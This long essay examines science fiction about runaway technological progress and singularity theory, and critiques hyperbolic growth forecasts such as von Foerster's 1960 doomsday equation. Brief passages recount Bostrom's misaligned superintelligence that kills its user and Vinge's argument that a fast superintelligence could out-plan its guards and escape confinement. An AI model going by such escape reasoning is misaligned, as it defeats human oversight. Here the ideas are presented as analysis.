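# Science fiction about runaway technological progress that ends in catastrophe, and what it says about the long-run future

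## Stories in which progress speeds up and then something ends

For about a century, science fiction writers have told stories in which technology advances faster and faster until some event ends human history. Everyone dies, machines inherit the planet, or people change so much that a reader would hardly recognise them. Over the same period, historians, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have seriously argued that something like this could happen, and these scholars and the fiction writers have borrowed freely from each other.

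*The Last Evolution*, which the American writer John W. Campbell published in the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1932, shows the whole pattern in a few pages. In the year 2538 machines do all the work. The human population has fallen from close to ten billion in 2100 to about two million, and most people spend their time playing games. Then a fleet arrives from another star with a beam that kills every living thing it touches but leaves machines unharmed. A second, much larger fleet is days away, so the machines use all their scientific knowledge to design one new machine, F-1, and finish it in a day. F-1 promptly builds a better machine, F-2, wrecking its own generators to do so. F-2 runs on the annihilation of matter, a power source that human scientists had known about for six centuries but never used. The second fleet kills everyone on Earth except two scientists, whom F-2 shelters under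 a dome. About a day later F-2 has made a being of pure energy, which orders the invaders home. The two survivors leave no descendants. After 125,000 years the solar system belongs to millions of energy beings, and F-2, worn and corroded, writes down the history before it too comes to an end.

Two features set these stories apart from others about the end of the world. First, technical progress speeds up, either in the story or in its backstory. Fast progress at a steady rate does not count. Second, some event then ends human history as the reader knows it.

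Neither test is about cause, which matters for Campbell's story because its catastrophe sets off the acceleration. The machines stay loyal throughout. The invaders do the killing, and the machines start redesigning themselves because of the invasion.

### Cases near the border

Asteroid stories do not belong in this group, because the rate of impacts does not depend on what people invent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a catalogue of disasters that could befall humanity, gives a rough rate of one impact every half a million years for rocks a kilometre or more across. Stories about natural plagues mostly fail to qualify for the same reason, although Bostrom adds that travel, the food trade and city life have made a global pandemic more likely than it used to be. Stories about engineered plagues can qualify if the organism comes out of a biology that improves at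 a rising rate. Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985) is an example. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry notes that biological technology in the novel turns people very quickly into something no longer human, without any help from intelligent computers.

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) fits this pattern less clearly. People live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine feeds them, entertains them and carries their conversations, and when it breaks down they die in masses. But any speeding up happened before the story opens. By then people worship the Machine and no longer understand it, and the plot is about decay. Humanity may also survive, since a few outcasts live on the surface and Forster's hero dies believing that they will carry on. The story probably belongs with those about dependence on technology, which can end just as badly without any acceleration.

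Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) doesn't fit this pattern. Long before the plot begins, people revolted against thinking machines in the Butlerian Jihad and banned them, and human history went on, with emperors, dukes and religions. The revolt's name alludes to Samuel Butler, whose *Erewhon* (1872) doesn't fit either, because its people give up advanced machinery for fear that machines would outgrow their makers. John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) conveys the giddiness of information technology slipping out of control but has no terminal point. David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005) and several other novels also end before the decisive event, which SF Encyclopedia interprets as one way for a writer to avoid describing the indescribable.

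Books also qualify if the event is part of the backstory. In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), it happens well before the opening chapter, and the characters live with its consequences.

### From Henry Adams to dated scenarios

*A Law of Acceleration* (1904), by the American historian Henry Adams, describes acceleration without a plot. It estimates that the world's coal output, counted as usable power, doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and concludes that the human mind would soon "need to jump". In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word robot, manufactured workers exterminate all of humanity except one man. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) follows the rise and fall of human species over some two billion years. In Campbell's 1932 story, the machines themselves advance faster and faster. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported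 a remark by John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, that progress seemed to be nearing a "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made that word popular in the 1980s and used it in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). As Stephens's *The Technological Singularity* (2015) retells the plot, a few people wake fifty million years from now to find everyone else gone. Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows characters who remain recognisably human while others rebuild the solar system into a vast computer. Since 2025 forecasters have published scenarios, which are dated, step-by-step stories of a possible future written to inform decisions or forecasts. The best known is *AI 2027*.

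Almost every later account quotes von Neumann's remark, which comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary by Ulam, his friend of twenty-five years. Ulam recalls a conversation about ever faster technology and changing ways of life, which together seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. That sentence already meets both tests. The wording is Ulam's, since he puts von Neumann's sayings in quotation marks elsewhere on the same page but not here. Ulam doesn't date the conversation. Stephens dates it to 1958, but von Neumann died in 1957.

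The sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines either. Von Neumann wrote about the subject himself in *Can we survive technology*, a 1955 essay for the magazine *Fortune*. He blamed the crisis on the planet having become too small and too poorly organised for its technology. He was worried about a limit on safety, and said explicitly that it was not a limit on progress. The term "essential singularity" is borrowed from mathematics, where it means a point near which a function doesn't settle towards any value, not even infinity. That fits a breakdown of prediction somewhat better than it fits runaway growth, though nobody knows whether von Neumann had this meaning in mind, or whether he used the word at all.

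Ulam also briefly assessed his friend von Neumann as a forecaster. Von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the fighting, were mostly right, but after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that von Neumann's view of history was too purely rational, perhaps because of too much game theory.

### Superintelligence, singularity, existential catastrophe

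A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. It might be a computer program, or a human brain improved by drugs, genes or implants. Speed alone could make a large difference, since a mind running a million times faster than ours would live through a subjective year in about thirty seconds. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good linked superintelligence to accelerating progress. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one. Good called this loop the intelligence explosion. F-1 building F-2 is the same loop, published in a pulp magazine thirty-three years earlier.

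The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress, usually driven by minds smarter than ours, becomes too fast for people to follow or control. According to SF Encyclopedia, the metaphor comes from equations whose graphs run off towards infinity and stop giving useful results. Writers do not always mean the same thing by the word. Good's version centres on the feedback loop, and Vinge's on the failure of prediction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the event in 2045 and draws growth curves that continue past it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reasonably objected in 2007 that these views conflict, since nobody can draw a curve past an event if its aftermath is unpredictable. Recent uses are looser still. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity" while denying that there was any single tipping point. A singularity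 that people live through and comment on, without a decisive moment, may pass the acceleration test but has no terminal point.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Bostrom's 2002 paper defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition changes the first of these outcomes to premature extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares this definition with others and explains that extinction is certain at some date because the universe will eventually run down, so only early extinction is a disaster that anyone could act on. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term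 potential, and divides such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out.

Greaves finds the word "potential" unclear. If a dictatorship took over the world with a 99 per cent chance of lasting until humans die out, a good future would still be possible. So if potential means the best future still open, humanity would have lost none of it. Yet "loss of potential" is plainly meant to cover such a takeover. She prefers to speak of losing a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

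None of these definitions is about *Homo sapiens* as a species. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that "humanity" should include any new moral agents we give rise to, and Greaves holds that replacement by machines need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient. So a story can pass the ending test without containing an existential catastrophe. Campbell's story may be an example. Roal, one of its last two humans, thinks the change is an improvement. Whether he is right depends on whether beings of pure energy can feel anything and live well. The narrator, itself a machine, calls the machines of 2500 happy and the energy beings eternal and omniscient, which leaves the question open. Conversely, a permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even though human history continued.

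### Shared premises or a shared ending

A story and an argument can reach extinction by quite different routes, so similar endings prove very little. Bostrom's paper begins by claiming that accelerating progress may be carrying humankind rapidly towards a critical phase. In Campbell's story, machines improve steadily in a settled world and start redesigning themselves rapidly only after the invaders come. One of Bostrom's routes to extinction is a badly programmed superintelligence. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. AI researchers would now call this misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not want.

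Campbell comes near that idea once. The first energy being F-2 makes tells F-2 that things of matter are inefficient and fires on it, and F-2 has to destroy it. The second, which works, remarks that F-2 had come close to destroying everything. The plot then moves on, and the aliens remain responsible for all the deaths. Bostrom considered attack by an extraterrestrial civilisation and thought it highly unlikely in the near future. The story and the paper therefore both describe an extinction, but they share hardly any of the steps that lead to it.

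The comparison has to establish whether a plot gives a reason for progress speeding up, such as machines that design machines, whether that speed takes control away from people, and whether the loss of control causes the ending. If the plot has all three steps, an argument against any of them is also an argument against the story as a picture of the future, and evidence for them counts in its favour. If the writer gave the ending a separate cause, as Campbell did, economic or technical evidence about accelerating progress has no bearing on whether people would die that way.

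Nonfiction forecasts are not always better argued than the stories. Adams's *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909) divides history into phases of thought, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the phase before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, is followed by an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase of about four. Thought then reaches the limit of its possibilities in 1921, or in about 2025 if the mechanical phase lasts a century longer. Adams took the rule from an analogy with electricity and gave no reason why history should follow it. In 1904 he had said of his formula of squares that any other formula would do as well. Campbell at least gives a mechanism, since each machine is better than the last at building the next.

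Vinge wrote both the novel and, in 1993, the most influential essay on the singularity, so agreement between the two is not independent support. Fiction can also shape people's judgment without anyone noticing. Bostrom describes a good-story bias, in which people get much of their sense of what is plausible from films and novels and so overrate the futures that make good plots. His example is the sudden extinction of humanity, with no warning and no successors. He thought this might be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but hardly anyone films it because it would be no fun to watch.

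## Growth curves that run to infinity on a date

Henry Adams named a year for the end of thought, and others have since named years for the singularity. Most kinds of growth don't imply such a date, because the quantity can keep increasing forever. Only one family of curves reaches infinity on a particular date.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The three quantities below all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 50.

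| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.98 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

The columns match in years 0 and 50, so someone who measured only in those years could not tell them apart. The hyperbolic column is 100 divided by the number of years left until year 100. It doubles after 50 years, then after another 25, then after another 12.5, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 100.

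The general equation is dx/dt = a·x^(1+e), where x is the size of whatever is growing, dx/dt is how fast it grows, a is a positive constant, and e measures how strongly size feeds back on the growth rate. If e is zero, growth is exponential and x is finite in every year. If e is above zero, 1/x^e falls by a constant a·e every year. It reaches zero, and x becomes infinite, at t = 1/(a·e·x0^e), where x0 is the starting size and t is the number of years since the start.

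With x0 = 1, a = 0.01 and e = 1, the formula gives the year 100, as in the table. With e = 0.1 it gives the year 1,000, and with e = 0.01 the year 10,000. No historical record is accurate enough to tell an e of 0.01 from zero, yet if e is zero the curve never reaches infinity.

Writers tend to call all runaway progress exponential. If each machine in Good's intelligence explosion needs a year to design a successor twice as good, progress is exponential and people have time to see it coming. If each successor instead takes half as long as the one before (a year, six months, three months), infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Stories in which machines leave their makers behind in a weekend need shrinking intervals like these, even if the characters call the growth exponential. Exponential growth can still end in disaster, since it will eventually pass any threshold, but the writer then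 has to say what the threshold is.

### The doomsday equation

The most famous hyperbola appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960, in the paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics (the study of systems that regulate themselves), wrote the paper with his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot.

Von Foerster and his students started from fruit flies, which multiply in a milk bottle until crowding stops them. The usual population equation therefore has a growth rate that falls as numbers rise. They proposed the reverse for people. Humans communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at staying alive and therefore grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with some power of the population, which gives the equation above in different notation, and estimated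 the power from data.

The data were 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The typical error was about 7 per cent. In the notation above, e comes out at 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population.

The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The physicist Victor Yakovenko, who refitted the curve with modern data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), calls the choice of day a joke. It almost certainly was, because the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

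"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also tested its method on the past. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date when population would become infinite to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper also reported that the formula, run backwards, put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which is many times the age of the universe.

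| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

On these totals the formula looks sound until about 1990, but its central idea, that growth keeps speeding up, had failed much earlier. The formula puts the yearly growth rate at 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960, 1.9 in 1975 and 2.7 in 1990. The real rate was above the curve at first. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) puts its peak at 2.1 per cent, when there were about three billion people, and by 1990 it had dropped to roughly 1.7. The faster growth of the 1960s kept the total on schedule for decades after the rate stopped rising.

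That misled careful people. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 contribution to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), dates the first shortfall to around 1993, roughly in line with Willms's finding.

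The formula becomes biologically absurd near the end. In November 2024, two years before the population becomes infinite, it implies growth of almost 50 per cent a year, or about one baby a year from every female human alive, whatever her age. It reaches one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before the end.

### Why births fell, and what the critics said

The great rise in population came mostly from more people surviving, not from larger families. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, explains in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept alive children who would once have died. Death rates cannot keep falling indefinitely, so that gain happens once. Parents whose children survive tend to have fewer of them, and contraception,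 women's education and the move to cities also lowered birth rates. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

Von Foerster had relied on a loop in which more people meant more ingenuity, which in turn meant more people. The loop broke when ingenuity kept increasing but no longer led to more births.

Specialists already knew where population growth came from, Spears says, and some critics were scathing at the time. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), an exchange with von Foerster, takes up eleven pages of *Science*. Mathematicians and demographers wrote to the journal calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Marvin Shinbrot of Stanford wrote that if the article had any effect it would be among fools, according to Observador's *Especialista da Universidade de Harvard prevê que o fim do mundo aconteça* (2024). Others made the more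 useful objection that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. Von Foerster replied in earnest and did not concede any of the criticisms.

The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the record in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports his finding that the hyperbola consistently beat standard demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The critics were right about the cause of growth, but the hyperbola still predicted better than the experts for a couple of decades, so a good run of predictions is weak evidence that a trend will last.

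Birchenall thinks von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own period for permanent ones. Someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, when farming spread, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, said in the Tiroler Tageszeitung article *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that the formula agrees exceptionally well with data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, but that fit does not make it a law.

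### Did the warning defeat itself?

At the end of the 1960 paper, von Foerster and his students proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. They calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half, and the world's birth rate has since fallen by about that much. A social media post called the paper a forecast that "helped prove itself wrong", and Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026) reprinted the post on the predicted date.

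The timing makes that doubtful. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, far too soon for an article published in November 1960 to have had much to do with it. MacEachern did find two public uses of the paper, though neither explains how it could have halved the world's births. A chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason to use pesticides, and it turned up in a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court.

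The wider alarm about overpopulation had larger effects, some of them cruel, including forced sterilisations in India between 1975 and 1977 and China's one-child policy, introduced in 1979. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without either policy, and Cohen calls the coercion counterproductive. Together, the warnings may have sped up the decline somewhat, but nobody has shown that this particular warning did.

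Von Foerster's intentions are hard to determine, since he had trained as a stage magician and remained a showman. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern reports finding an early draft among his papers in which humanity choked to death in 2026, a word later changed to "squeezed." He also found a letter from a woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, who wrote that the problem would soon solve itself if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. MacEachern concludes that if von Foerster was betting on this remedy, events proved him right. That does not mean he brought it about.

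In 1960 the press went along with the doomsday framing. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race", and Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). Last month the date passed mostly as a joke. Microsoft Outlook went down that day, and Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) collected comments from people who thought the outage might be the predicted doomsday. Several reports noted that the current worry is too few births. Birchenall calculated a mock doomsday, Tuesday 5 May 3108, by extending Japan's population decline to the whole planet.

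Ta Nea also repeated the old confusion between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity on a date. It reported that von Foerster had studied exponential growth, and that the population would have tended to infinity by now if it had kept growing at the 1960 rate. Three billion people growing at 2.1 per cent a year, the highest rate on record, would have become only about 12 billion.

### What infinity in a formula means

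A mathematical singularity is a point at which a formula gives an infinite or undefined value. On 14 November 2026 von Foerster's formula had no real value, because it required raising a negative number to the power 0.99. Yakovenko notes that if the exponent is rounded to 1, the formula turns negative after the singularity, which gives a population of minus several trillion. Reaching a singularity means only that the formula has stopped describing the world, which must have happened some time earlier.

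Physics has a recent example. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of water and air. The proof, which Live Science covered that month, shows that the equations can "blow up", meaning that under a smooth outside force the fluid's speed becomes infinite after a finite time. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved the same without any outside force. Real water will never move infinitely fast, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous, with no molecules in it, and that description is wrong at small enough scales.

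If a trend is heading for infinity on a date, it has to end before that date, and the people living through it will see something change. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) put the singularity for both population and the economy at 2052, give or take ten years. They expected a smoothed-out transition to some qualitatively new behaviour, which they thought might already have begun. The curve doesn't show whether that behaviour is extinction, a plateau or smaller families, so a novelist who ends the world at the singularity has invented that ending.

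### Later curves and their dates

Two curves fitted to world economic output reach infinity on dates that have already passed. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits a hyperbola to output from the year 1000 to 1955 that reaches infinity in 1972. Actual growth diverged from the curve around 1955, seventeen years earlier. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* fits a steeper hyperbola to the years 1 to 1973. It matches the estimates almost perfectly and reaches infinity on 23 July 2005.

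Yakovenko's refit of population is more careful, partly because he plots 1 divided by the population. This turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line heading for zero, so departures from it are easy to see. He finds that no single law fits the last two thousand years. Growth was roughly exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with the population multiplying by about 2.7 every 2,800 years, and then gradually sped up. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The line from then until 2000, if extended, reaches zero in 2030, when the population would be infinite.

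After 2000 the population data bend away from the hyperbola. Yakovenko argues that this was inevitable because population growth can't keep accelerating once its characteristic time is shorter than a human life. He says that on a hyperbola this time equals the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. He therefore replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline that mirrors the rise.

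The history in this account is more convincing than the forecast. Yakovenko borrowed the rounded-off peak from physics, where similar curves turn back just before they would reach infinity, and his choice of that shape puts the peak in 2030. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Popular Science gave the population as about 8.3 billion in October 2026, above his maximum, although the World Bank figures he used run slightly lower than others. His curve also falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of 75 million people a year, while about 60 million people die each year at present. Deaths will rise as populations age, but births would still have to drop almost to nothing. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two late.

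Ray Kurzweil's curves, best known from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), stay finite in every year, as he acknowledges. He plots computing power per dollar and finds exponential growth whose rate is itself rising exponentially. His date for the singularity therefore depends on a threshold. He chose 2045 because he estimates that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times higher moves the date by ten years. The curve also doesn't show how computing power becomes intelligence, which is the larger step in his argument.

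Another of Kurzweil's charts shows the gaps between milestones in evolution and technology shrinking towards the present. But people remember recent milestones in more detail than ancient ones, so a similar list drawn up in 1900 would probably have shown events crowding together around 1900. Characters in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* also argue over growth curves.

The most serious attempt to fit such a curve to economic output is Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Roodman used estimates of gross world product, the output of the entire world economy, going back to 10,000 BCE. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, as in the equation above, and random shocks make actual history one of many possible outcomes. The economy explodes in most of the simulated futures, with a median date of 2047. Roodman takes this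 as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable, though he doesn't expect infinite output. He also allows for an implosion through environmental damage or AI.

The ancient data are an obvious weakness, since nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the range the model gives for them, but only a fifth should land there if the model is well calibrated. The most likely reason is that the old figures are smooth guesses that leave out the real ups and downs.

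A bigger problem is that output per person in the leading economies has grown exponentially, at a constant rate, for the past 150 years, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. His explanation in an earlier post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, is much like the reason von Foerster's equation failed. New ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires ever more people looking for them. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who had extra ideas, and growth sped up. Then richer families began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people.

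Davidson does not rule out explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30 per cent a year. If machines could do the work of researchers, extra output could again pay for extra researchers, who could raise output further, without any growth in population. Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research therefore matters more to Roodman's forecast than another fit to the last twelve thousand years of data.

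## Writing about a future the author cannot predict

A growth curve cannot be used to predict what happens after it breaks down. Vernor Vinge argued that past a certain moment, the prediction horizon, nothing else can be used to predict it either. He made this argument in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and the *Whole Earth Review* printed a version of his talk that winter.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected people to create minds smarter than their own in one of four ways. Computers might become conscious and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single mind. A person and a computer might become so closely connected that the pair would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depended on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades,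 so Vinge expected success within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Years later, in an interview quoted by the novelist Jo Walton in *A Finite Future* (2011), he said he still expected it by 2030 unless something like a nuclear war intervened.

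He explained the expected speed by comparing animals with people. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each change has to be tested in the world. People can test changes in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster still would leave people as far behind as people left the animals, and it could also design its own successor, as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

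Vinge thought nobody could prevent this. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that banned one would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He also doubted that people could keep such a mind locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have years to plan an escape in a few of their minutes. He did not trust built-in rules either, because a machine with strict rules would lose out to machines without them.

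The argument that competition would defeat any ban is strongest when the banned technology offers a large advantage. Governments have kept people from cloning human beings for decades, but no army or industry would gain much from doing it. Vinge also allowed that the singularity might be impossible, in which case he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, followed by a golden age without further progress. Processor clock speeds did stop rising around then, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing. Vinge thought that even if nobody could stop the singularity, people could still influence its course by choosing its starting conditions.

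Vinge wrote that the singularity left his fellow novelists facing an "opaque wall across the future". Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to get the technology right, felt it first. They could once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful reasoning led to something unknowable within decades. In a 2012 lecture, Vinge said this was a problem whether or not the singularity ever came, because many readers expected it and found a realistic future without it unconvincing.

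Vinge had met the problem himself in the 1960s. In his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), scientists connect a chimpanzee to a computer, which makes the animal clever enough to escape. Vinge proposed a sequel in which a human being gets the same treatment. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) recounts, from an essay by the writer Ted Chiang, that the magazine editor John W. Campbell turned it down on the grounds that nobody could write such a story. Campbell himself had written in 1932 about omniscient energy beings that filled the solar system, but he had an old machine describe them from outside.

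The blog post dismisses Campbell's rejection as silly, since he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. It adds that we can describe how other creatures perceive the world even though we can't imagine being a dog. But people are cleverer than dogs, so the comparison doesn't answer Campbell's objection, which was about a mind cleverer than the writer's.

### How much the wall hides

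The prediction-horizon argument has three steps.

1. Nobody can foresee the choices of a mind much smarter than their own.
2. After a certain point, such minds decide what happens.
3. So nobody can foretell anything specific about what happens after that point.

Vinge defended the opening claim in an interview with Reason magazine, calling later events "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". The comparison overstates the case because people, unlike flatworms, can ask questions about things they cannot picture and reason successfully about many of them, such as eleven-dimensional spaces.

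An amateur playing the world chess champion cannot predict the champion's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the champion. Yet the amateur can predict with near certainty who will win. Similarly, an author who cannot predict a smarter mind's choices may still be able to predict the outcome. The amateur can do so because the rules are known and the champion wants to win. If the champion might be letting the opponent win, the prediction fails, even though the champion is just as skilled. Knowing what a smarter mind wants therefore matters more for predicting how things end than following its thinking.

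Mathematics offers another way to know something about a mind more capable than one's own. When OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September, nobody had to follow how the AI agents had found it, because a computer could check every step. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but it requires a precise statement of what is to be proved and a complete list of steps. A plan for running a country has neither, since nobody can write down exactly what would count as success or trace every consequence in advance. People living alongside superhuman minds might therefore be able to trust their theorems but not judge their policies.

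Some facts about the far future are safe to state now, because even minds much cleverer than ours could not decide everything. No mind, however clever, can send a message faster than light or get more energy from the Sun than the Sun gives off.

Vinge wrote a good deal about what lay past the wall. He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. To illustrate, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought an immortal mind would have to keep growing, because a mind of fixed size would end up like a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. He also imagined minds of roughly human ability surviving as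 components of larger ones, some of them doing nothing but signal processing, and thought this might be more frightening than extinction. He could not have written any of this if nothing specific could be predicted. It seems much harder to predict how such minds would get things done than to predict the limits they would work within.

Unpredictability does not favour a good or a bad ending. Vinge considered both extinction and a golden age possible, and he came to think the new era too different to fit our ideas of good and evil. That is hard to accept for extinction, which does fit those ideas. Treating the unknown as a reason for dread or for hope means assuming something about what the new minds would want. Evidence about that can only come from before the new era begins, from how people build the machines and what the early ones do.

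### An empty planet and several explanations

Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skips the event that Vinge could not predict. Its characters use bobbles, mirrored spheres inside which time stops, so a person can step out a million years later feeling that no time has passed. Some time in the twenty-third century, everyone outside the bobbles disappears. Those who come out later find that the continents have moved, unfamiliar animals have evolved, and fifty million years have erased every trace of civilisation.

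A few of them have formed a settlement that uses bobbles to travel forward in time, collecting stragglers in the hope of gathering enough people for a lasting community. On one jump somebody leaves Marta, one of the leaders, outside, and she grows old and dies alone on the empty planet while the others skip ahead. Wil Brierson, a policeman, has to find out who did it. His undeserved reputation as a great detective comes from novels his son wrote about him after he vanished into a bobble. In Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009), Walton calls Marta's diary the key to the murder and says she never tires of rereading it.

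Stephens calls the plot a pair of linked locked-room mysteries, one about Marta's killer and one about the disappearance of humanity. The suspects' theories about the disappearance include alien invasion, environmental collapse and nuclear war.

The *Introduction* to *Singularities*, a 2013 academic book on these stories, describes with some irony how Vinge dismisses each theory. He finds alien invasion too paranoid and pessimistic, ecological crisis nonsense, and nuclear war an outdated twentieth-century fear, since human beings are too resourceful to be wiped out by a few bombs. These are judgments about human character that nobody on the empty planet can test, because the evidence is gone.

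The remaining theory comes from Tunç Blumenthal, who entered his bobble later than the others and so saw more of the period before the disappearance. He says that almost every measure of progress grew exponentially for two thousand years. From the nineteenth century on, people who extended the trends got predictions that seemed absurd but came true, such as vehicles faster than sound by the middle of the twentieth century and men on the Moon soon afterwards. By 2200 people could raise human intelligence, which is "the basis of all progress". He guesses that by the middle of that century they could have achieved any goal anyone could state objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still have been goals, but nobody from his own time could have understood them. So he thinks it absurd to call the event the Extinction, and instead calls it a Singularity, a place where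 extrapolation breaks down.

His history is wrong. Yakovenko found that no single law fits population over the last two thousand years, and output per person barely grew for most of that time. An exponential curve also never breaks down. The break comes from the separate claim that people learn to increase intelligence, and the curve is used only to date it.

The growth curve is also no help in choosing between his theory and the others. If people in the 2250s could achieve any goal they could state, one of them could have killed everyone else. Vinge's point about human resilience counts against a nuclear war, because some people would probably survive one, but it is much weaker against a weapon from a civilisation with almost unlimited powers. Stronger growth makes the empty planet easier to explain by a departure, but also by a massacre. Both theories predict an Earth without people, and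 neither predicts that any remains would be left after fifty million years.

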